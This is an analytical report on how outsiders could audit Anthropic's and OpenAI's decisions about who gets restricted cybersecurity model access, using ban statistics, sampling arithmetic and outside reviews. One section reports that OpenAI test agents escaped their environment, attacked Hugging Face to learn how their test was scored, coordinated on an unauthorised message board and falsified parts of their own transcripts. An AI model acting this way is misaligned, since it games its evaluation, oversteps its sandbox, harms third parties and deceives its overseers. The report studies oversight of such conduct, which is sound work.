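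All these checks concern Anthropic's own scanning. As Cornelißen points out, a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own software and quietly patches never appears on the dashboard. Anthropic's scanning accounted for about 4% of the roughly 134,500 flaws in the October totals. Outsiders can therefore check Anthropic's own use of its model fairly well but know little about what the organizations it vetted have done.

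OpenAI's published results don't fill this gap either. In April, SecurityBrief US reported, OpenAI said that Codex Security, a tool that monitors code and suggests fixes, had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for high- or critical-severity flaws. Fixes are a better measure of benefit than findings. But the figure covers only one tool, and OpenAI didn't say how many of the fixes came from members of its trusted-access program.

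### Bans, appeals and misuse

Anthropic does regularly publish figures on banned accounts. When it launched its Transparency Hub, a set of pages about its safety practices, it promised periodic reports on bans, appeals and overturned bans (Anthropic, 2025). The first figures covered the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), and the company released the most recent ones in July (Anthropic, 2026). The last column of the table is calculated from the company's rounded numbers.

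| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous half-year, and it overturned about one in ten of the bans that users appealed, up from about one in thirty. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to correct them. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how many of the others had good grounds for appeal.

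Anthropic's stated reasons for bans have also changed. Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy in its report for early 2025. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added violations of its terms of service and of its rule on supported regions, so a user may have been banned only for signing up from an unsupported region. But the wording was the same for the last two periods, so this change doesn't explain the jump in 2026.

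These figures cover all of Anthropic's users and don't separate out its trusted-access programs. A firm that Anthropic refuses trusted access doesn't lose an account, so neither the refusal nor any complaint about it belongs in the table. If Anthropic withdraws a firm's access to the restricted capabilities but lets it keep using the ordinary models, that probably doesn't count as a ban either. If Anthropic does ban an approved user, the table doesn't distinguish that ban from the 11.4 million others.

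Anthropic also reports on content moderation and complaints under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but only for certain features of its chat service. Anthropic's *Security* page describes the company's September threat report as a set of case studies, so the report can't be used to calculate a rate of wrong approvals.

OpenAI has at least hinted that it is concerned about wrong approvals. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reports that when OpenAI introduced Blue and Red in August, it also planned stronger barriers against unauthorized users joining the program. The article doesn't give the number of unauthorized users, if any, who had already joined.

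Anthropic has published one unflattering figure about restricted capabilities. In August it disclosed that 133 million exchanges with contractors had run with its bioweapon filters off over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The disclosure shows that Anthropic can count how many times people used its models without a restriction that normally applies, and that it is sometimes willing to publish the number. The figure doesn't measure misuse, because the contractors may have asked nothing dangerous.

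### The two companies compared

The table below lists what each company has reported about its cybersecurity programs. It uses Anthropic's figures for all users where those are the nearest equivalent. "Not found" means that searches found no published figure, which is weaker evidence than the company's statement that none exists.

| Quantity | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Not found | Not found |
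| Approvals | About 200 organizations chosen for Glasswing by June; not found for the Cyber Verification Program | "Thousands" of users in 2,000 organizations and workspaces, September |
| Refusals | Not found | Not found |
| Refusals by reason | Not found | Not found |
| Appeals | Not found for the programs; 398,000 against account bans, all users, January–June 2026 | Not found |
| Reversals | Not found for the programs; 42,000 overturned bans, all users, January–June 2026 | Not found |
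| Withdrawals | Not found for the programs; 11.4 million account bans, all users, January–June 2026 | Not found; admitted removing some Blue users after a technical fault, without a number |
| Misuse by approved users | No figure in the Glasswing updates or the Transparency Hub | No figure in the program announcements of April and September |
| Countries | "More than 15" for the June group, without a list | Not found |
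| Sectors | Named, without a count for each | Named, without a count for each |

The approvals row is the only row where both companies give a number for their programs, and they count different things. Either company could publish a higher number next year without getting better at judging applicants.

### Reasons for withholding information

In May, Anthropic gave totals and a few examples instead of detailing all the flaws that Glasswing partners had found. It explained that most of them were too recent to publish. Security researchers normally wait 90 days after finding a flaw before they publish it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, so that users have time to update.

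An Anthropic spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the partners themselves had originally asked for the confidentiality agreements that kept them from sharing their findings, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. Anthropic loosened the agreements in May so that partners could share findings and methods with other companies and the public.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found "something fishy" in the figures because so few of the reported flaws had patches. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has the stronger argument on unpatched flaws, since publishing them early would help attackers. Its explanation for the low number of patches is also plausible: maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down. But Schneier is right that outsiders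 couldn't confirm the partners' totals, which remain unconfirmable from outside.

Neither company appears to have said why it left out the numbers of applications and refusals. Anthropic's reasons for withholding details of flaws don't apply to these numbers, because publishing how many firms a company turned down wouldn't reveal a flaw in anyone's software or what any partner found.

The case for withholding names is stronger. Criminals could target a known member to steal its access, and a rejected applicant might lose customers if the refusal became public. Even totals could identify someone in a very small group, for example if only one bank in a country had applied for Anthropic's highest tier. A company could avoid this by combining small groups or reporting over a longer period.

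Counting is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Anthropic published its figures on 11.4 million bans and 398,000 appeals just over three weeks after the half-year ended.

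## What a reviewer needs to see to find wrong decisions

Suppose two developers each receive 10,000 applications for access, and each publishes a total of 9,415 approvals and 585 refusals. (All these numbers are invented.) In both cases, 100 applicants would misuse the model and the other 9,900 have a legitimate need for it. The first developer uses Screen A, a fairly careful review that refuses 90 of the 100 misusers, along with 495 legitimate applicants. The second uses Screen B, which refuses 585 applicants at random. On average, Screen B refuses only about six misusers and approves the other 94.

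| | Screen A | Screen B (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers refused | 90 | 6 |
| Misusers approved (wrong approvals) | 10 | 94 |
| Legitimate applicants refused (wrong refusals) | 495 | 579 |
| Legitimate applicants approved | 9,405 | 9,321 |
| Total refusals | 585 | 585 |
| Total approvals | 9,415 | 9,415 |

Someone who read only the published totals couldn't tell the screens apart, though Screen B lets in nine times as many misusers. Learning that about 85% of Screen A's refusals were wrong wouldn't help much either, because that figure is high even though A is by far the better screen. Screen A wrongly refuses only 5% of legitimate applicants, but misusers are so rare that this means 495 wrong refusals out of 9,900 legitimate applicants, against 90 correct refusals out of 100 misusers. If 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants were misusers and Screen A had the same error rates, only a third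 of its refusals would be wrong.

### How many files to re-examine

To tell the screens apart, a reviewer could take a random sample of approved applications and decide each one again. Suppose a developer has approved N applicants, K of them wrongly, and the reviewer reads n files, never the same one twice. The probability that the sample includes at least one wrong approval is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

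Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n files from N, so the fraction is the probability of missing every wrong approval. For P to reach 95%, the reviewer needs roughly

n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/K)) × (N − (K − 1)/2)

With N at 9,415, this comes to about 294 files for Screen B, which has 94 wrong approvals. Screen A has only 10 wrong approvals, so it requires about 2,440 files, or a quarter of all approvals.

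A reviewer therefore has to read many files to find a mistake made under a good screen, but 294 are enough to rule out a screen as bad as Screen B. A sample of that size would contain three wrong approvals on average under Screen B. Under Screen A, there is about a 73% chance that it would contain none. Finding no wrong approvals in 294 files would be good evidence that the developer isn't choosing at random, but it wouldn't show that every approval was sound.

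A reviewer can tell the two screens apart with even less reading by checking the refused files. In a random sample of 60, the reviewer would expect to find about nine misusers under Screen A and fewer than one under Screen B.

All these calculations assume that the reviewer can recognize a misuser from the file, but an applicant who lied well enough to fool the developer has probably left a convincing file. If only five of Screen A's ten wrong approvals left any visible sign, the reviewer would need about 4,240 files to find one. If none did, reading every application would not help. Reviewers can also mistake sound approvals for wrong ones. A reviewer who misjudged 1% of sound approvals would flag about three of them in a sample of 294 from Screen A, which on average contains only 0.3 wrong approvals.

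A reviewer looking for wrong approvals needs more than the application form. Records of what the user did after getting access would help most, followed by the results of the identity check and the notes of the staff who decided. Even with all of these, a reviewer can judge whether a decision followed the rules more easily than whether it was right, because staff can follow every rule and still approve someone who later turns to crime.

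### What appeals and bans leave out

Successful appeals reveal some wrong refusals, and bans of approved users reveal some wrong approvals. Both are easier to count than the mistakes themselves, but in the invented example neither count would reliably distinguish the two screens. If one in twenty wrongly refused applicants appealed and won, Screen A would produce about 25 successful appeals and Screen B about 29. Both developers would report five bans if the first caught five of its ten misusers and the second, which barely monitors its users, caught five of its 94.

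Real appeal figures come from a small and unusual minority of cases. Few users appeal when Anthropic bans them, for example, but American health insurance offers better evidence about who appeals. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run plans under the public insurance program for older people and often require patients to get approval before treatment. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by the health-policy organization KFF, only 11.5% of refusals that year led to an appeal. Insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the refusals they reconsidered on appeal.

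Reversals on appeal don't show that four in five refusals were wrong. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), from the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined a random sample of refused requests and estimated that 13% had met Medicare's coverage rules. The same office's earlier study of appeals from 2014 to 2016 found that insurers reversed about 75% of the refusals that people challenged. The two figures cover different years, and the older one includes refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. But much of the gap is probably because patients and doctors with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and they can send documents that the insurer didn't have the first time.

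The reversal rate overstates the share of refusals that are wrong, but there are still more wrong refusals than reversals. In 2018 the insurers refused 1.5 million requests and reversed 86,193 of those refusals after an appeal. If 13% of that year's refusals were wrong, appeals corrected fewer than half of the roughly 195,000 wrong refusals.

The gatekeeper's incentives also affect the reversal rate. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that patients appealed 18% of refusals for stays in skilled nursing facilities and won 95% of those appeals. KFF suggests that insurers may be routinely refusing this care when they shouldn't. It also notes that an insurer that rejects an appeal faces an independent review, and that losing the review lowers the plan's public quality rating, so granting the appeal may be safer. An AI developer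 might likewise approve a persistent applicant to avoid bad publicity, or reject nearly all appeals because no outsider will review them.

Bans have a different problem, which statisticians call selective labels. Reviewers can see outcomes only for the people who were let in. In the standard example, bail, a court can learn whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not whether one it kept in jail would have. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in lending and cites research that found that testing a credit algorithm only on approved borrowers gives a misleading picture of its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

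A developer that adjusts its screening using only data on approved users can also come to trust a bad rule. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which a model accepts only people with a certain feature, and all of them turn out well. When the model is retrained on only those people, it puts as much weight on the feature as it can, because the data include nobody who lacked it. Similarly, a developer that approved only firms with a particular certificate, and had no trouble with them, could become confident in the certificate without learning whether the other firms were dangerous.

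Lenders could learn more by approving a random few of the applicants they would normally refuse. Doing the same for the most dangerous AI capabilities would be reckless. A developer could perhaps try it in its lowest access tier, with close monitoring, but would still miss any misuse that the monitoring didn't detect.

### A random check of refusals in practice

The inspector general's study shows how an outsider can re-examine confidential refusals on a large scale. The office asked 15 of the largest insurers to list everything they had refused in the first week of June 2019, which came to nearly 283,000 refusals. It drew 500 at random, half of them refusals to approve treatment and half refusals to pay for it. It dropped 70 that fell outside the study and obtained the files for the other 430. Experts in Medicare's rules checked all of them, and doctors also assessed 162 that depended on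 medical need. If a doctor thought the patient had needed the refused service, or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three doctors discussed the case.

The reviewers could also find out why decisions had been wrong, which totals would not have shown. Some insurers had applied criteria that weren't in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. Others had asked for documents that were already in the file. In one case, an insurer traced a refused payment to a programming error that it thought might have affected 163 other requests.

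A similar study of access decisions would face at least two of the same difficulties. In several cases, the inspector general couldn't tell whether a refusal was improper because official guidance was too vague about when insurers could add their own criteria. A reviewer at Anthropic or OpenAI would have this trouble more often because neither company promises to approve applicants who meet its published criteria. The reviewer would therefore need the internal instructions that staff follow.

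The other difficulty is making sure the files are complete. The insurers supplied the records themselves, and although the inspector general's staff asked for missing documents, they couldn't verify that they had received everything. In at least three cases, the insurer reversed its refusal or paid the claim after the office asked for its data, which shows that a company can change a decision once it knows someone is checking. A reviewer should therefore get the full list of decisions, with their dates and outcomes, before telling the developer which files to produce. If the developer publishes totals, the list should match them.

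The reviewer would also do better to draw a separate sample from each tier and type of applicant, because overall figures can hide a high refusal rate in one group. KFF reports that insurers refused 65% of requests for stays in long-term care hospitals, compared with less than 8% of requests overall. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* points out that the combined figures insurers publish don't show which services they refuse. A developer might likewise treat large companies well and small ones badly. If small firms made up only 2% of applicants, a simple random sample of 300 files would include only about six of them.

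### Which evidence suits which question

Developers are reluctant to open their records, so it helps to know when a reviewer needs internal access and when more examples would be enough. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this for audits of AI models. They did not test how well people can check application files or access decisions, so their numbers don't directly apply to those.

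The study simulated an auditor by training a small neural network, called a probe, to do three auditing tasks. For each task, it varied how much of the audited model's internal workings the probe could access, how many queries or responses the probe had, and the probe's size, which was the study's measure of computing power. It ran every combination 64 times.

In the first task, the probe estimated a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, with gaps of different sizes, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries at a time. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers,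 which the auditor already has.

The second task, which used 1,500 small models, was to catch a dishonest developer who responds to a query with the model's answer to a different one. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, its score rose by an average of 0.08 with the raw number behind each answer. It rose by another 0.06 with the internal layer closest to the output and 0.05 with the layer closest to the input. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

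In the third task, a probe had to decide whether a large language model's reply was a lie. The four models tested came from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to a single internal layer improved the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, a probe trained on 100 conversations scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a probe trained on 3,000 conversations without it. But when the researchers tested probes on kinds of lies absent from the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and full access.

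Auditors would probably do worse than these probes on the same tasks, because the researchers had the correct answers to train the probes with, while an auditor investigating a real developer usually doesn't know which responses are false.

The results suggest, by analogy, that a reviewer who suspects a developer of treating two groups of applicants differently should start by asking for many decisions, even without the reasoning behind them. Suppose a developer refuses 5% of qualified applicants from one country and 10% from another. With a standard statistical test, a reviewer would need about 430 decisions from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The reviewer would still have to read some files to rule out an innocent explanation, such as weaker evidence from applicants in the second country.

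A reviewer who suspects that a developer has falsified its records would need the original submissions, the messages between staff and the computer's record of when each file changed. A longer list of approvals and refusals won't help much, because it would look the same whether staff wrote down their reasons at the time or invented them when the reviewer arrived. The lie-detection results also suggest that a reviewer who has learned to spot one kind of fraud may miss another.

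### Letting reviewers read confidential files

Application files can contain passports, client contracts and details of a company's defenses, so a developer can't simply email them to a reviewer. One alternative is a secure reading room, either a physical office or a locked-down computer system, where reviewers can read files but not take them away. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) propose suitable controls, including environments that block exports, logs of each session, security screening of reviewers and access that expires automatically. Their paper, published by the British think tank RUSI with support from Google, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It concerns access for outsiders who test AI models, for which a major fear is model theft.

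Most of these controls would also work for application files, but they give the developer some power over the review. Session logs could show the developer which applicants the reviewer is investigating. If nothing can leave the room without permission, the developer also decides which notes the reviewer can keep. A fairer arrangement would let the reviewer take out counts and coded notes that don't identify anyone, and would have a third party hold the logs and release them to the developer only if there is a security incident.

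Outsiders have already worked under somewhat similar conditions at OpenAI. Goyal and colleagues note that three investigators spent six days in the company's offices in 2026. The investigators were examining a hacking incident involving its AI agents, not access decisions. No developer appears to have opened a reading room for its application files.

A developer could instead send out a sample of redacted files. This is simpler and protects applicants better, but redaction can remove what the reviewer needs. The reviewer needs a company's name to look it up in a business registry, and its country to check whether the developer approves firms in some places and refuses similar ones in others. The developer could replace names with codes, leave in each firm's country and size, and let the reviewer see a few randomly chosen files in full. The reviewer should also choose the sample, since the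 developer could otherwise pick its best decisions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have released such a sample.

Neither method stops a developer from rewriting a file beforehand, but a tamper-evident log would make that easier to detect. Each time staff made a decision, the system would compute a hash, the kind of fingerprint Anthropic publishes for software flaws, from the new record and the previous hash. The developer would regularly publish the latest hash or give it to someone outside. If the developer later altered or deleted an old record, every hash after it would no longer match the published ones.

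Such a log can't show that a record was true when staff wrote it. It also can't reveal an application that nobody logged, unless applicants get receipts they can check against the log. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to keep such a log of its access decisions.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a related safeguard for agencies that use AI to help judge grant applications. The AI scores each proposal and explains its scores, and a human panel makes the final decision. The agency keeps the model and the scoring rules secret, but an auditor or appeals board can verify that the agency evaluated a particular proposal as it claims. If a developer used AI to help screen applicants, the same safeguard could let a refused firm confirm that it faced the same test as everyone else. It wouldn't show that the test was good, or that the people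 who made the final decision treated the firm fairly.

### Sending in test applicants

A reviewer can also avoid using confidential files by applying for access under a false identity. Because the reviewer invented the applicant and knows it should be rejected, they can tell that any approval is a mistake.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, has done this with radioactive materials. For *Nuclear Security* (2016), GAO investigators set up three fictitious companies, rented an empty space for each, and applied for licenses to hold a dangerous quantity of material. They didn't try to make the premises look like a working business. Two applications failed after officials visited and asked questions. In the third case, the official accepted the investigators' assurances, and they got a license. They used it to get agreements to buy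 several batches of material that together would have reached a more dangerous category, which the license didn't cover.

Three fake applications are too few to estimate how often the licensing system fails, but they can expose a very bad screen. In the invented example, Screen B would approve three fake misusers in a row about 83% of the time, and Screen A about 0.1% of the time. Comparing the two screens took 294 files when the reviewer relied on approved applications. The test works only if the fake applicants resemble real misusers, and a government investigator may be better or worse at deception than a criminal.

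GAO's test also led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to update its guidance in 2019 to require an in-person visit to every unknown applicant. But by March 2026 the commission had not adopted GAO's recommendation that sellers confirm a buyer's license with regulators before handing over material in the category the fake companies had applied for. In a later test, GAO investigators used shell companies and forged licenses to buy radioactive material twice, according to Physics Today's *Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials* (2022).

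A reviewer can also use test applicants to look for wrong refusals. The reviewer could recruit two real, equally qualified firms from different countries, have them submit matching applications, and compare the answers. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) planned a similar test of companies that make DNA to order, which screen customers in case someone tries to build a pathogen. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* described a plan for customers with different attributes to order sequences of varying risk in 2024 and 2025. EBRC doesn't appear to have published the results.

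A private group would find it harder than GAO to run this kind of test on an AI developer. Both companies check identity documents, and forging one is a crime. An outsider would probably need the developer's consent, and the executives who gave it would have to keep the test secret from the staff who judge applications.

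## Outside reviews: scope, access and the right to publish

An outsider will usually need the developer's permission to read application files or send in test applicants. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outside reviewers see much more of their internal work. The best-known of these reviewers studied how AI models behave and how well the companies supervise them, not how staff decide on applications. Their terms are still relevant because anyone reviewing access decisions would also have to negotiate which questions to ask, which records to see and what to publish. Two older reviews, at Google and Microsoft, are more directly relevant because they concerned which customers should have a service.

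### Google's and Microsoft's customers

In 2019 Google was preparing to sell a service that recognizes celebrities in films and television programs. Facial recognition can also be used to track people without their consent, so Google commissioned a human-rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a nonprofit that advises companies. BSR published a summary, *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019). Google offered the service only to approved media and entertainment companies, defined "celebrity" narrowly and let celebrities opt out. Google said the assessment helped shape these limits.

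A review at this stage can improve the rules before they have harmed anyone, but it can't show whether staff follow them, because nobody has applied yet. BSR was also working for the company whose product it assessed, and the public got only a summary of the assessment.

In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence for parts of the report, and that the company had cut off the unit's use of some storage and AI services.

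Smith also said that the reviewers had read Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, but not the material that the customer had stored, which the company's privacy commitments protected. He acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft couldn't get. An earlier review, which Microsoft described in May 2025, had relied on documents and interviews with employees and found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken the terms of service. That review was confined to the company's side of the relationship and had apparently missed something that journalists uncovered three months later.

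A reviewer at Anthropic could see more than Microsoft's lawyers did, except where a customer was exempt from data retention.

Smith, not the law firm, told the public the result of Microsoft's review. Lawyers owe their duties to the client, so a company can keep unfavorable details of such a review private without breaking any promise to the public. Still, the review ended with Microsoft withdrawing access, a more concrete result than most reviews of AI developers have produced.

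### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. METR sent two of its staff and a Redwood researcher working for it under contract. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

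METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The team had seven questions to answer. The three basic ones were which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehavior. The other four were about the order of events, how the agents worked together, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

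OpenAI also chose the dates the investigators could examine. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), they were limited to 7 to 13 July. METR gives an earlier start, 26 June, but nearly all the records it read were from 7 July or later. Either way, the period ended before the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. METR also couldn't examine OpenAI's handling of the incident or its planned repairs, so it couldn't assess whether the repairs would work. OpenAI gave some of that work to other advisers. It wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, had helped it confirm key findings and identify changes to make.

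The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and worked mainly from a copy of an unauthorized message board, where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators could not question the main model involved. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

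The team found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had been looking for a way to cheat on their test and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some had also falsified small parts of their own transcripts.

OpenAI shared more records as the work went on. The visit was supposed to last two days, but the company invited the team back twice after the team raised questions about the data. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in, which could make participation in the attack look more common than it was. For the third visit, it added a much broader set, covering agents that had used the message board whether or not they had attacked anyone. On that visit, the team also corrected its mistaken belief that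 the name of one of the main organizing agents referred to a phase of a project.

### Checking that the records are complete

METR checked whether it had received everything by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. Some transcripts were incomplete.

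A reviewer of access decisions could adapt this method if there were a second set of records that the developer hadn't compiled. Persona, which checks identities for both companies, might have one. The reviewer could draw 100 applicants from Persona's records for a program and check whether each appears in the developer's list of decisions. If all 100 did, the reviewer could be 95% confident that the list left out fewer than 3% of the applicants Persona had checked. This method would still miss applicants who never reached an identity check.

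METR's way of reading the transcripts would be riskier to copy. Many were millions of words or word fragments long, so the team gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. These analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the team found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had lied. Application files are much shorter, and a few people can read the 300 or so needed to detect a very bad screen, so a reviewer has less reason to rely on the developer's own model.

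### What OpenAI could cut

OpenAI agreed to let METR describe the general scope and terms of the work, but could remove any other non-public information from the report.

METR marked the cuts in its public report. It said on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR put its paraphrases in curly brackets. It also noted in the text where OpenAI had cut some details of how the main model was trained and used.

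One OpenAI researcher told the team that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might help explain why so many joined in. The team could not investigate this because it was outside the agreed scope. Readers learned a lot about how the agents cooperated but little about how far OpenAI's training had encouraged it.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR said in a footnote that it depends on good relations with developers and knew its report might discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It said this influenced some of its judgment calls about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A reviewer of access decisions who hoped to return the following year would be under the same pressure, and marking the redactions wouldn't reveal its effects.

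No law required OpenAI to invite outside reviewers. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident didn't even trigger mandatory reporting in California, where the rules cover only narrowly defined critical incidents. OpenAI wrote that METR and Redwood's assessment had informed its own analysis.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead investigators is married to a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. METR replied that the board member had joined after the investigation ended, and that it doesn't take funding from the leading developers. AI companies and safety officials say that the field is small and people who have worked at these companies are well suited to judging their models.

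That defense is reasonable for tests of advanced models, which few people know how to run, but it is weaker for access decisions. Deciding whether a testing firm's credentials are genuine takes knowledge of the security industry and experience in checking files. Many auditors, licensing officials and fraud investigators have that experience and have never worked for an AI company.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) offer a stricter test than the absence of personal ties. They ask whether evaluators can use their own judgment and publish without undue influence, run and repeat their tests, and keep working over time. In their study of 12 African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed the work but didn't control the computing, data or funding never had more than partial independence. They count free credits from a provider as only partial control,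 because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, METR was only partly independent at OpenAI, where it relied on the company's credits and on usage limits that the company raised tenfold over the three visits. Reviewing application files takes far less computing, so it would be cheaper to do independently, but the reviewer would still depend on the developer for the files.

### The dispute over editorial control

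Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company's safety practices. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day. Both meant embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

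Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Amodei thought these evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Editorial control is the reviewed company's power to approve, cut or block what a reviewer publishes.

The evaluators answered with conditions of their own. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published an open letter whose signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), they asked for:

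- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors
- direct access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results, with protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and points of view

The conditions are sensible, although the coalition's members had an interest in asking for generous terms because they stood to get some of this work. The last condition would also help with access decisions, since an evaluator who knows biosecurity may not notice that a cybersecurity program is turning away small firms.

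On 22 September OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. In a review of access decisions, a delay would let the developer reverse the refusals that the reviewer had questioned, as a few American health insurers did when the government asked for their files. That would be good for those applicants, but the reviewer would need to count the decisions as they stood before the review began, or the published error rate would be too low.

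In private, Anthropic and OpenAI asked for more than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside one developer could take its secrets to another. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

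Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications. It kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and that reviewers can tell readers when the cuts are large.

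Anthropic's reply confirms part of the account, because a right to approve a report is editorial control, even if the company intends it to be temporary. New firms may need the freedom to publish most, because they have no reputation to protect them in a dispute with the company. OpenAI's position is easier to reconcile with its public promise if reviewers can describe what is missing.

The companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets. An evaluator who sees how a company trains its models could, even by accident, reveal something that saves a competitor months of work. But a person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The missing details about the main model in the Hugging Face report are an example.

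A review of access decisions would involve much less of this overlap. The reviewer does not need to see training methods or computing budgets, and the most sensitive documents belong to the applicants. The developer could reasonably want to hide exactly how it detects impostors, since criminals would use that information, but the reviewer could leave this out and still publish how many refusals looked wrong, for which kinds of applicant and for what reasons.

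### How the talks ended

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything itself because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

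Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet it was paying Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, which it had named in September as its first embedded evaluator. The Next Web noted in its headline on the announcement that Anthropic had said this was not how it should work. Because Accenture sells cybersecurity services, it would have a further conflict if it ever reviewed access decisions. It could be judging competitors, or want access for its own testers.

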